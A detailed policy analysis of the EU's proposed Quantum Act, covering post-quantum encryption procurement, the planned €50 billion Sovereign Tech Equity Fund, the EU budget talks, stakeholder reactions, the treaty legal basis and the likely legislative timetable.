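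New algorithms can fail too. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Nobody had deployed it, and its designers withdrew it the next day. It relied on a different mathematical problem from the standards NIST has already published, so the result is no reason to delay using those. The paper does not discuss European procurement, but a reasonable inference for the Act is that public contracts should let the buyer replace an algorithm without replacing the whole system. In the ministry's case, the supplier would have to deliver a new signature method as an update within, say, 90 days. In *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), Germany's cybersecurity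 agency, the BSI, also recommends combining an old and a new algorithm, so that breaking one does not immediately expose the data.

### Who would pay

The administrations that buy the systems would bear most of the cost. Neither the Act nor the planned equity fund would pay for a ministry's new smart cards. Tying the duty to new purchases keeps the extra cost down, since a ministry buying a document system would have paid for one anyway and suppliers can spread the development cost over many customers. Replacing equipment before it wears out is much more expensive, and the 2030 target will require some early replacement.

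In July 2024, the US government estimated that switching federal agencies to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. European costs could differ considerably because 27 governments run their own systems, and some have older equipment than others. A large ministry can hire a team for the work, while a small regional authority may have only two IT specialists, who also run its email.

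The European Policy Centre suggested that the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, an EU body that manages cybersecurity funding, distribute money for the switch. The money could pay for things that many administrations each need once, such as a tool that finds old encryption or a model contract with an upgrade clause. If 500 authorities each spent €40,000 on legal advice for such a clause, they would spend a total of €20 million on nearly identical documents.

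## The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund and the money behind the Act

Public administrations would mostly pay for their new encryption themselves. For companies, the Commission plans a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), which would buy stakes in firms working on quantum and other strategic technologies. In early December 2026, the text of the Quantum Act included the fund, which had a target size but no committed money.

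### Why a quantum law contains a general technology fund

Even when the EU budget has room, EU financial rules generally require a "basic act", a law that authorises the activity, before the Commission can spend on something new. For STEF that law would be the Quantum Act, according to Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026). The Commission writes more cautiously that the proposal "lays the groundwork" for the fund. This caution is justified, because after the Act is adopted the Commission would still have to set up STEF with national governments, other partners and the European Investment Bank (EIB) Group, which consists of the EU's public bank and its venture capital arm, the European Investment Fund.

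The Act refers to "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF", according to HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). This wording would make quantum companies eligible without guaranteeing them a particular amount or defining "strategic". A manufacturer whose factory has become a strategic project would be an obvious candidate, but a software firm with no factory would have a harder time qualifying, even if its code were widely used in Europe's quantum computers.

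The quoted text covers only quantum technology, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the fund would extend to all technologies the EU considers critical. Investing in AI or biotechnology would therefore require a broader clause in the Act or authorisation in another law.

The Commission could have proposed a separate law for the fund, as it did in 2015 for the European Fund for Strategic Investments, a large programme of EU-backed loans and investments. That law took less than six months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission most likely used the Quantum Act because it was about to publish a law on a strategic technology whose companies are short of capital, and a fund for such companies fits into it reasonably well.

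The drawback is that two negotiations now depend on each other. A biotech company in Ghent could wait longer for investment because governments disagree about who may supply amplifiers for quantum computers. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by moving the fund into a different law, or by limiting the Act's clause to quantum and authorising the rest of the fund elsewhere.

Only money from the EU budget needs this legal basis. In 2023, five governments and the EIB Group used their own money to set up the European Tech Champions Initiative, a fund for technology companies. Willing governments could start a smaller version of STEF the same way before the Act becomes law.

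### What the budget talks have to settle

The Act has no fixed budget, so the amounts for the grand challenges, the hubs and the shared test sites are not yet known. These amounts and the EU's contribution to STEF depend on the long-term budget that starts in 2028. A tight budget could therefore hurt the field by reducing both research grants and the size of the fund. The plan reserves no part of the fund for quantum companies.

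The leaders of the 27 governments discussed that budget on 26 November, the day after the Commission proposed the Act. They met for 12 hours and reached no agreement, according to AiSeek's *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026). The headline of The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026) also describes them as far from an agreement.

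António Costa, president of the European Council, had proposed a budget of about €1.58 trillion for 2028 to 2034. AiSeek describes this as roughly 10 per cent below the Commission's original plan. It also cites a second account that puts the reduction at €220 billion to €230 billion, which would be about 12 or 13 per cent. The two accounts may use different price levels.

Costa's proposal sets aside €140 billion to repay what the EU borrowed during the pandemic, and Costa said that defence spending would rise by 232 per cent. Quantum sensors for navigation might qualify for some of the defence money, but a university group working on better qubits would find it much harder to get.

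Parliament wants a larger budget. *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in November its industry committee voted by 61 to 13, with 12 abstentions, to give the planned European Competitiveness Fund €264.35 billion. The Commission had proposed €234.3 billion for the fund, which would combine 14 existing EU funding instruments. *MEPs warn Costa* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on the day the Quantum Act appeared, members of Parliament also warned Costa that they would not approve a long-term budget unless it grew.

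The Competitiveness Fund, a spending programme that would mostly give out grants and guarantees, would be a natural source for the EU's share of STEF. The Commission's plan gives the Competitiveness Fund's digital strand a little over €50 billion over seven years. If STEF took €10 billion of that, nearly a fifth of the strand would go into shares, leaving less for grants to quantum laboratories, chip designers and others who rely on it. Supporters of STEF in the research community might want to find out where its money would come from before they lobby for it.

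EU leaders will resume the budget negotiations at their summit on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). Two days after the November meeting, Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt that they would agree by the end of the year.

A failed summit is normal at this stage. Leaders failed to agree on the 2014–2020 budget in November 2012 and succeeded the following February. They settled the current budget in July 2020, less than six months before it began, and this time they still have a year. If they miss that deadline, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending ceilings until there is a deal. That would keep the EU running, but many of its programmes expire at the end of 2027, and a new investment fund would be easy to postpone.

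### Who would pay and who would choose

Virkkunen called the €50 billion target a "starting point", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, supports it, according to HedgeCo. The Commission estimates that Europe's whole push for technological sovereignty would need about €500 billion, ten times the fund's target.

The EU, national governments and partners such as the EIB would put in public money, which the Commission wants to use to attract private investors. The amount each would contribute is not yet settled. The distinction between public and private contributors is also unclear in practice, since a state-owned development bank may invest on commercial terms and a pension fund for civil servants may count as a private investor.

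STEF would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than the EU's existing schemes, Stanciuc reports. The longer term matters for quantum hardware because a typical venture capital fund lasts about ten years, after which it has to sell its shares and return the money to its investors. If it buys into a quantum computer maker in its fourth year, the company has six years to become valuable enough to sell. A company that needs 12 years to build a reliable machine may have to accept a foreign buyer halfway through because the fund has to sell, whereas a public fund with no closing date could keep its shares until the machine is finished.

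The EU has not yet settled who would decide on the investments, and it has tried more than one arrangement elsewhere. At the European Innovation Council (EIC), an EU body that supports young technology companies, the Commission initially took the final decision on each investment. In 2021 and 2022, a dispute over whether it should continue to do so left start-ups waiting many months for money the EU had promised them. The Commission then handed the job to an outside fund manager, with the EIB as adviser. For the newer Scaleup Europe Fund, it chose the Swedish private equity firm EQT as manager.

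An outside manager can usually act faster and is harder for a minister to pressure. But EQT aims to make a profit for its investors, while STEF would also have political aims, such as keeping companies in Europe. If an American group offered to buy a quantum company for three times what STEF paid, a commercial manager would probably want to sell. The Commission would have to decide in advance whether the manager may refuse such an offer, and tell private investors its decision before they join.

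According to one press report, the details of the fund are due in February 2027. The Commission's summary of the proposal gives no date, and the budget talks could easily cause a delay. For comparison, the Commission announced the Scaleup Europe Fund in May 2025 and completed the final legal steps in August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *€5 billion target for EU's new Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026). That fund made its first investments in autumn 2026, starting with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. This was fairly quick by EU standards, but the Scaleup Europe Fund is only a tenth the size of the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund.

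### The funds that already exist

Three European instruments already provide equity to technology companies, directly or through other funds.

| Instrument | Size | How it invests | Largest ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council | Part of the EU's research programme | Directly, mostly in young companies | €30 million |
| European Tech Champions Initiative | €3.75 billion | In private funds, which choose the companies | Depends on each private fund |
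| Scaleup Europe Fund | Target of €5 billion | Directly, in companies that are already growing | €300 million |
| STEF (planned) | Target of €50 billion | Directly, in strategic companies | Not yet known, but meant to exceed €300 million |

The EIC usually joins funding rounds that someone else leads. When Pasqal raised €100 million in 2023, the EIC was among the investors, but Singapore's state-owned investor Temasek led the round. The lead investor generally negotiates the price and main terms, so even a company with early EU backing may have to go abroad to find one.

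The Tech Champions Initiative puts public money into large European venture funds so that they can make larger investments, and the funds' managers choose the companies. According to the EIB Group, these funds now hold shares in 15 "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. That figure shows that the managers have access to successful companies, but not that the companies needed public money to succeed.

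The Commission hopes to increase the Scaleup Europe Fund from €5 billion to €25 billion, Stanciuc reports. If it does, the fund could make larger investments itself, which would weaken the case for STEF. The two funds would also seek money from many of the same pension funds and insurers.

Another EIB programme, TechEU, has a goal of €70 billion for European technology by 2027. This is more than STEF's target of €50 billion in equity, but it includes loans and guarantees, so it does not replace that equity.

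### A €600 million round

A Commission official told reporters that the existing funds lack "larger tickets aimed to finance our strategic companies", according to HedgeCo. A hypothetical example shows the size of the gap. A quantum computer maker in Munich needs €600 million for a factory and its next two machines. That amount is unusual but realistic, since Quantinuum, a company with American and British roots, raised about $600 million in 2025. If the founders and investors value the Munich company at €2.4 billion before the round, it is worth €3 billion afterwards and the new investors own a fifth.

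Suppose the EIC and the Scaleup Europe Fund both invest their maximum, and STEF provides the rest.

| Investor | Investment | Share of the round | Stake in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council | €30 million | 5% | 1% |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €300 million | 50% | 10% |
| STEF | €270 million | 45% | 9% |
| Founders and earlier investors | None | None | 80% |

Without STEF, the company would have to find €270 million elsewhere, quite possibly in the US. The size of STEF's stake depends on the company's valuation. If that were only €1.2 billion before the round, the same €270 million would buy 15 per cent.

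A 9 per cent stake would not normally let STEF block a sale to a foreign buyer. The fund would have to negotiate a veto, which other investors dislike because it may lower the price they can get for their shares. STEF could therefore spend €270 million to keep a company European and still see it sold abroad a few years later, although the fund would probably profit from the sale.

The example exaggerates the gap in one respect, because private investors normally provide a large part of such a round. If they put in €300 million, the EIC and the Scaleup Europe Fund could cover the other €300 million, and the company would not need STEF. The gap is more serious for a round of €1 billion, about the size of PsiQuantum's, where the two existing funds would leave €670 million uncovered. The Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion would also be enough for only 16 investments of €300 million across all the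 technologies it supports.

Few European quantum companies have reached this stage. IQM, a Finnish maker of quantum computers, raised $320 million in 2025, which is less than the Scaleup Europe Fund's maximum single investment. An American firm, Ten Eleven Ventures, led the round, which is the pattern the Commission worries about. European companies may also be asking for less than they could use because they know how little is available. The size of past rounds is therefore a poor guide to how much they would raise if a larger investor existed.

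By the same numbers, quantum would probably receive a small part of STEF. With an average ticket of €500 million, €50 billion would pay for 100 investments. EU quantum start-ups raised about €1.1 billion in total in 2025, equal to about two investments of that size. Even if the sector grew several times over, it could not sensibly absorb a fifth of STEF in the fund's first years, and AI companies, which need enormous amounts for computing, would readily take the money.

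### How much private money the target requires

How much private money STEF needs depends on the public share, which the budget talks will largely determine. If the EU, governments and the EIB provide €10 billion, private investors have to provide €40 billion, or €4 for every public euro. If the public share is €20 billion, the private share falls to €30 billion, or €1.50 for every public euro.

A ratio of four to one would be demanding for a fund that deliberately takes high risks. It would be easier to reach if the €50 billion included money that private investors put directly into the same companies. In the Munich example, the Commission could then count the whole €600 million towards the target, although STEF invested only €270 million. EU programmes often report such totals as investment "mobilised". Anyone judging STEF in 2035 will need to know whether the €50 billion includes this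 private money.

Private investors will also ask how the fund would share losses. Suppose STEF raises €20 billion from public sources and €30 billion from private ones, and then loses €5 billion. If everyone invests on the same terms, each side loses 10 per cent of its money, or €2 billion for the public side and €3 billion for private investors. The EU could make the fund more attractive to private investors by agreeing to take the first losses. They would then lose nothing, and the public side would lose €5 billion, a quarter of its money.

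Such an offer would bring in more private capital but weaken one of the main reasons for wanting it. Private investors are supposed to provide discipline, because they lose their own money if they choose badly. The more the EU protects them from losses, the less their participation counts as evidence that a company is a good investment.

### The case for more European equity

Stanciuc quotes Virkkunen's argument for the fund, that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance". Stanciuc also cites a Financial Times report that Europe attracts only about 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, the same share that Virkkunen gives for private quantum funding. If both figures are right, the shortage affects European technology companies in general rather than quantum companies in particular. That supports the Commission's choice of a fund for many technologies, but it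 also makes a quantum law an odd place for it.

Unlike a grant, public equity could give a company a large European lead investor that sets the terms of a funding round and accepts a longer wait for its money. Taxpayers would share in the profit if the company succeeded. The Commission's wish for such an investor is understandable after Pasqal's listing on the Nasdaq, which will probably bring the company more American shareholders.

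In March 2026, while the Commission was still finishing the Act, the think tank CEPS (2026) made its own case for public equity. It proposed an EU Quantum Sovereign Fund to help companies cross the "valley of death" between a promising technology and an established industry. CEPS describes a deadlock in which buyers wait for mature products and investors wait for credible revenue. It considers Europe's venture capital markets fragmented and poorly suited to this kind of risk.

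CEPS wanted to place its fund within InvestEU, an existing programme in which the EU guarantees part of any losses to persuade the EIB and other public banks to make riskier investments. The EU has set aside about 40 cents for every euro it guarantees under InvestEU, so a €10 billion guarantee requires a reserve of about €4 billion. A fund for quantum start-ups would probably need a larger reserve, because many of them will fail, but the same money would still support more investment than if the EU bought the shares itself.

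The CEPS fund would have reserved money for quantum companies. Under STEF, they would have to compete with AI firms that already have customers. But a quantum-only fund couldn't invest elsewhere if the technology took 15 years longer than expected, and its manager might support weak companies just to spend the money. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a small share of STEF for quantum, with the right to return what the sector can't use.

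Both funds would address only half of the deadlock that CEPS describes. Equity lets a company survive longer without customers, but the Act's measures on public orders would have to provide the customers.

### Whether private investors would come

Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. STEF would be in the second group, since the Commission cannot order a pension fund to invest.

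The EU's semiconductor policy supports this view. The EU wants to produce 20 per cent of the world's chips by value by 2030, but the Commission forecasts only 11.7 per cent. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors pointed out that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the money the plan relied on. The rest had to come from governments and companies, whose plans changed. Intel, for instance, cancelled a factory in Magdeburg that would have cost about €30 billion. By contrast, the EU and its partners paid for EuroHPC's supercomputers themselves and received them.

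The record is more mixed than Gupta suggests. The European Fund for Strategic Investments also depended on private money, and in 2020 the Commission announced that it had passed its goal of mobilising €500 billion. The auditors had already criticised how the EU counted the results, finding in 2019 that some of the money went to projects that could have found other financing and that some of it replaced loans the EIB would have made anyway. Nobody knows how much of the investment was new.

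That fund also consisted largely of loans and guarantees for things like energy, broadband and small businesses, which rarely lose everything. Investors in quantum companies have to expect to lose their whole stake in several of them. STEF's managers would be seeking private money on much harder terms, and would need a few good early results before cautious institutions joined in large numbers. Raising the fund in stages, starting with perhaps €10 billion, would be more credible than waiting for commitments of €50 billion.

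### Crowding out and the choice of winners

A poorly governed STEF could also distort prices or crowd out private funds, HedgeCo warns. Suppose a start-up wants to raise €100 million. A private fund values it at €400 million before the round and asks for 20 per cent. STEF, under pressure to spend, values it at €600 million and asks for 14 per cent. The founders choose STEF, so the private fund loses the deal and the public gets a smaller stake than €100 million would have bought at the private fund's valuation.

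Research on public venture capital gives some reassurance. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that, across 25 countries, companies with both public and private investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and markets with more public venture capital had more funding overall. This could be partly because governments invest in the most promising companies. Canada is the best-known counterexample. *Crowding out private equity* (Cumming and MacIntosh, 2006) concluded that funds with generous tax breaks there outbid other investors so often that the total supply of venture capital may have shrunk.

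The difference seems to depend on whether public investors pay the same price as everyone else. STEF could require a private investor to set the price of each round and provide at least half of the money. This would have prevented the overpriced deal in the example, but it would also stop the fund from investing when no private investor will lead, which is the situation the fund is meant for. The Commission could allow exceptions for technologies with clear security value and publish its reasons for each one.

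Governments might also use the fund to support favourites, since each of the 27 contributors would like some of the money to go to its own companies. Engineers still disagree on how to build a quantum computer, so a fund that makes a few very large investments would be betting on technology that even physicists can't judge with confidence. Private partners offer limited protection against bad investments. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025 despite heavy investment from Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs and loans from the EIB.

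A fund that avoided choosing between quantum companies by giving each one €20 million would only repeat what the EIC already does. The staged funding of the French PROQCIMA programme is a better model. STEF could promise the Munich company its €270 million in three parts and pay the second and third only if independent tests confirmed that the machine's error rate had fallen as planned. The company would have less certainty about funding for its factory, and private investors in the same round would have to accept that the public money might stop halfway.

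## First reactions and the decisions ahead in Parliament and Council

Early reactions to the Act are mostly favourable. Industry groups and researchers agree that Europe should build a quantum industry, and object mainly to particular rules or to things the Commission left out. But most of those who have commented work in the field, so they have a reason to welcome a law that promotes it.

### Dublin and the industry associations

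The European Quantum Technologies Conference, the sector's flagship event, met in Dublin five days after the proposal came out. Stanciuc describes the mood there as a mix of relief and worry. A Commission official called the proposal Europe's "one big shot". Henna Virkkunen said the quantum sector should be worth more than €150 billion by 2040, and that the next few years would decide whether Europe becomes an industrial power or leaves others to commercialise its research.

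The €150 billion is a forecast for the global market, so it does not show what the Act could achieve. European companies' share would be worth €50 billion if they won a third of that market, in line with their share of the world's quantum companies, but €7.5 billion if they won 5 per cent, in line with Europe's share of private funding.

Cécile Perrault of QuIC welcomed the Act in Dublin but objected to its limits on critical components. Before the proposal, she had said that 80 per cent of the components in Europe's quantum computers come from Europe, according to The Quantum Insider's *Europe Looks to Quantum Act to Turn Research Strength Into Industry*. This helps to explain the mixed reaction, because many European suppliers would gain from a preference for European parts, but the computers still need the other 20 per cent. Some of the 80 per cent may also come from British or Swiss companies,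 or from European factories with American owners, which would all fail the control test.

On the day of the proposal, Bitkom (2026) said that Europe must turn its research lead into marketable products and that digital security depends on the switch to quantum-safe encryption. Both points match the Commission's aims. The software industry may be harder to satisfy. BSA (2025), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and IBM, asked in December 2025 for an Act based on openness and investment in software and deployment. The control test conflicts with that openness, so these companies have good reason to lobby for a wide exception.

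### The researchers' verdict

The Science Media Center Germany questioned two law professors, Matthias Kettemann and Urs Gasser, and three technology experts, Tommaso Calarco, Adrian Schmidt and Thomas Schmaltz. According to the centre's summary, they said that the Commission has understood the strategic importance of quantum technologies and that the industry now needs reliable conditions. A company planning a factory would want to know how much support it can expect over five or ten years, but it cannot learn this from the Act until governments agree on the next long-term budget.

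Calarco is a physicist who advises the Commission, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *On the Path to Quantum Leadership*. Before the proposal, he said Europe needed "critical mass", by which he meant cash, speed and joint action, The Quantum Insider reported. By that standard, the Act does best on joint action, through the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative. It provides no cash, and its speed depends on Parliament and the Council.

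Kettemann calls the Act an important step and thinks Europe starts from an excellent position, which it did not have in other key digital technologies. His main criticism is that the Commission treats quantum technology almost entirely as a matter of industry and security and pays too little attention to its effects on society.

### The missing rules on ethics, standards and use

Kettemann wants the Act to contain basic ethical principles while designers can still take fundamental rights into account from the start. Timing could matter, for example, for helmets with magnetic sensors, which researchers already use to measure brain activity. A hospital could use such a helmet to find the source of a patient's seizures, and a haulage company could use it to check whether its drivers are paying attention. Engineers can easily make the helmet delete the raw signals after each measurement while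 they are still designing it. This becomes much harder once thousands of helmets are in use and customers have built services on the stored data.

Existing EU law covers part of this case. Data protection law restricts the use of health data, and the AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The haulage company might escape the ban, because attention is not obviously an emotion, but it would still have to justify collecting the data. The gap is clearer in quantum computing. Decrypting someone else's intercepted messages is usually a crime, but no EU law specifically requires companies that rent out quantum computers to check whether their customers are trying to do it.

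Kettemann also argues that technological sovereignty includes a say in the international rules. He points to a common vision from the G7 countries, principles from the World Economic Forum and a recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, dated May 2026 in the European Parliament briefing. The Commission could have borrowed from these texts, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving principles out. Another list of principles would change little unless it had consequences. Principles in the Act's preamble would mainly guide courts and officials, whereas making them a condition for EU grants would affect what laboratories and companies do.

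### A law with two pillars

In September 2025, Kop and Forrest proposed a much more extensive law in *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act*. Its industrial pillar would include an agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research. Its regulatory pillar would sort uses of quantum technology by risk, with stricter duties for the riskier ones. Companies could test new products under a regulator's supervision in "sandboxes". The rules would apply to what people do with a device, whatever technology is inside it, so a limit on reading brain signals would cover ordinary sensors as well as quantum ones.

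Technical standards would come first. Kop and Forrest want the Act to require a quality management system for quantum technology, inspired by the one for medical devices. An auditor would certify how a company works instead of testing only its finished product. The helmet's manufacturer would have to document who is responsible for safety, how it tests each version and what it does when a customer reports a fault. It could then improve the sensor without waiting for lawmakers to update the rules. For high-risk uses, certification would lead to a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

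Kop and Forrest also want European standards bodies to work closely with NIST in the US, and they want a new EU office to assess the technology and track weak points in its supply. The office could be useful even without the rest of their plan, since the Act would let the Commission restrict components and someone would have to judge which ones are critical.

Their claim that standards can carry democratic values is less convincing. A standard can specify how to measure a helmet's accuracy, but whether an employer may make drivers wear it is a political question. The engineers on a standards committee, many of whom work for manufacturers, have no mandate to answer it.

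Gasser is more cautious about when to legislate. In the Technical University of Munich interview *Technology standards currently offer a greater chance of success than regulation* (2025), he explains why he and his co-authors on a *Science* article, including Kop, want international standards before laws. Both proposals rely on a quality management system, but the *Science* article proposes developing it before any legislation, while Kop and Forrest would write it into the Act.

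### The case for waiting, and how to test it

DIGITALEUROPE warned that early rules could freeze business models. In its recommendations for the EU's quantum strategy, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had also asked for a rigorous impact assessment and detailed talks with start-ups before any new law.

Detailed technical rules can miss the machines they are meant to cover. If the EU imposed extra duties on quantum computers with more than 1,000 qubits, a company could avoid them by building a machine with 900 very reliable qubits, which might be more powerful than a rival's machine with 5,000 unreliable ones. The AI Act had a similar problem. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and Parliament and the Council had to add them during the negotiations.

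DIGITALEUROPE's example, the delay to the AI Act, supports its case less well. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay is a good argument for Gasser's order of standards before laws, but not for leaving standards out of the Quantum Act.

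A simple limit can also last a long time. In 1990, the United Kingdom banned researchers from growing human embryos for more than 14 days, although nobody could keep one alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. Scientists did not come close until 2016. The rule set a clear boundary and left researchers free to choose their methods. Kettemann wants something closer to this than to a qubit threshold.

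Lawyers could settle part of this dispute by checking how existing laws would treat 20 likely uses of quantum technology. If those laws covered 18, amending them would be simpler than writing new quantum rules. If they covered only half, the industry's advice to rely on them would look much weaker.

The EU could also test the quality management system with volunteers. A start-up with 15 employees that needed one of them to do the paperwork full-time would be using 7 per cent of its staff, a heavy burden for a company without a product. The objection would be much weaker if the work took a few days a month and helped the company win customers.

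The hardest thing to measure is how soon the market will settle on designs that are difficult to change. Kop and Forrest warn that intervention becomes far harder after a certain point. One sign would be an increase in the time it takes to switch suppliers. If moving a program from one company's quantum computer to another's took a week in 2027 and six months in 2030, customers would be getting locked in even without regulation. But if a standard set in 2027 no longer fitted the machines of 2029, the industry would have been right to ask for more time.

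For now, the evidence supports a few general principles and a fixed date for reviewing them. Detailed product rules would be premature for quantum computers but make more sense for sensors, which are closest to the market and can collect data about people.

### The treaty articles and what they allow

The Commission prepared the Act under Articles 173, 180 and 184 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to the European Parliament briefing. Parliament's file lists the same articles as the Act's indicative legal basis.

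| Article | What it covers | What it means for the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | Industrial policy | The EU can support national action but not harmonise national laws |
| 180 | EU research activities | The EU can run programmes and promote cooperation between companies, universities and research centres |
| 184 | Research programmes that only some countries join | The participating countries must agree and provide the funding, to which the EU can add |

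Laws under Articles 173 and 184 go through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, so no single government has a veto. Both articles require the EU to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, but it does not have to follow the committee's advice. Article 184 could be useful for expensive projects because it could, for example, let five countries pay for a shared quantum chip factory without waiting for the other 22.

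These articles are an awkward basis for the Act's binding rules. A ban on buying from certain companies, or a duty to ask for post-quantum cryptography, looks a lot like harmonising national procurement law, which Article 173 does not allow. The Commission would probably also need Article 114, the single-market article that is the legal basis for most of the AI Act. The EU's Chips Act combines both articles. Adding Article 114 would not change the voting rules, but it would matter in court, because judges can annul a law that rests on the wrong article.

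The legal basis also limits how far Parliament could go towards Kop and Forrest's plan. A complete system of product rules would need Article 114 as its legal basis, and evidence that differing national rules obstruct trade or are likely to do so. Few countries have any rules on quantum products, so such evidence would be hard to find.

### Who would negotiate

Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy will probably lead on the Quantum Act, because it handled the Chips Act and is responsible for research policy. The internal market committee could claim a role because of the procurement rules. The lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its amendments and later negotiates with the Council.

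In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article before ministers agree on a position. At least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block that position. France and Germany together have about 34 per cent, so they would need only two more countries, such as Denmark and Austria. Their joint list of priorities for the Act is therefore an important guide to what can pass. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland together have about 26 per cent, so they would need another large country such as Italy.

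The Commission also keeps some control over its text. At first reading, where the EU now settles most laws, the Council needs unanimity to adopt a change that the Commission opposes. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose. Parliament and a majority of governments therefore usually need the Commission's consent for a major change, such as letting any foreign company bid.

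### The timetable

Few dates are fixed. Ireland chairs most of the Council's meetings until the end of 2026, followed by Lithuania in the first half of 2027 and Greece in the second. National parliaments have eight weeks from receiving the proposal in all official languages to object that member states could achieve its aims better themselves. If they cast a third of their votes against the proposal, the Commission must review it but may keep it unchanged.

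Later dates are forecasts, and the pace of earlier laws is the best guide to them.

| Law | Proposed | Political deal | In force | Quantum Act in force at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Raw Materials Act | March 2023 | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2028 |
| Chips Act | February 2022 | April 2023 | September 2023 | July 2028 |
| AI Act | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 | March 2030 |

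The Chips Act is the closest precedent, since it also combined research, industrial support and supply-chain security. If the Quantum Act moved at the same pace, the Council would agree on its position in September 2027, under Greece's presidency, and reach a deal with Parliament in February 2028. The Quantum Act could move faster because it is less contentious than the AI Act and the Commission wants to speed it up after the recent findings in cryptography. The equity fund and the budget talks could slow it down. At the AI Act's pace, a deal would come in July 2029, just after the next European elections, and a new Parliament would have to finish the work.

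The European Commission wants the Act to help Europe become a global leader in quantum technology by 2030. If the law takes effect in July 2028, that leaves two and a half years. This is about enough time to build a test facility, but it would take much longer to see whether the facility has produced an industry.

### What lawmakers are most likely to change

The procurement rule is the most obvious candidate for amendment. Stanciuc considers it the part of the Act with the "sharpest edges", and the European Parliament briefing had already advised members that Europe needs both international research cooperation and protection for its security interests. Lawmakers could keep the rule but define control more precisely, or give manufacturers several years to replace a restricted component. They may also argue about who approves the list of critical components. Parliament usually prefers a procedure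 that lets it veto such decisions, while governments tend to prefer one in which their own experts vote.

Governments will probably try to soften the duty to align their national programmes, since they fund most of those programmes. Parliament has more reason to strengthen the duty and to add the ethical principles that Kettemann wants. The Council could easily concede a short article on principles with a review after three years, because it would cost governments almost nothing.

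Moving the encryption purchasing duty to another law could help it more than rewording it. Parliament and the Council received the amendment to the NIS2 cybersecurity directive ten months before the Quantum Act, and it already deals with post-quantum cryptography. If they have not finished that amendment, they could move the duty there, so that ministries would not have to wait for a dispute over foreign suppliers to end. But NIS2 is a directive, so each country would then have to write the duty into its own law, which could use up much of the time saved.
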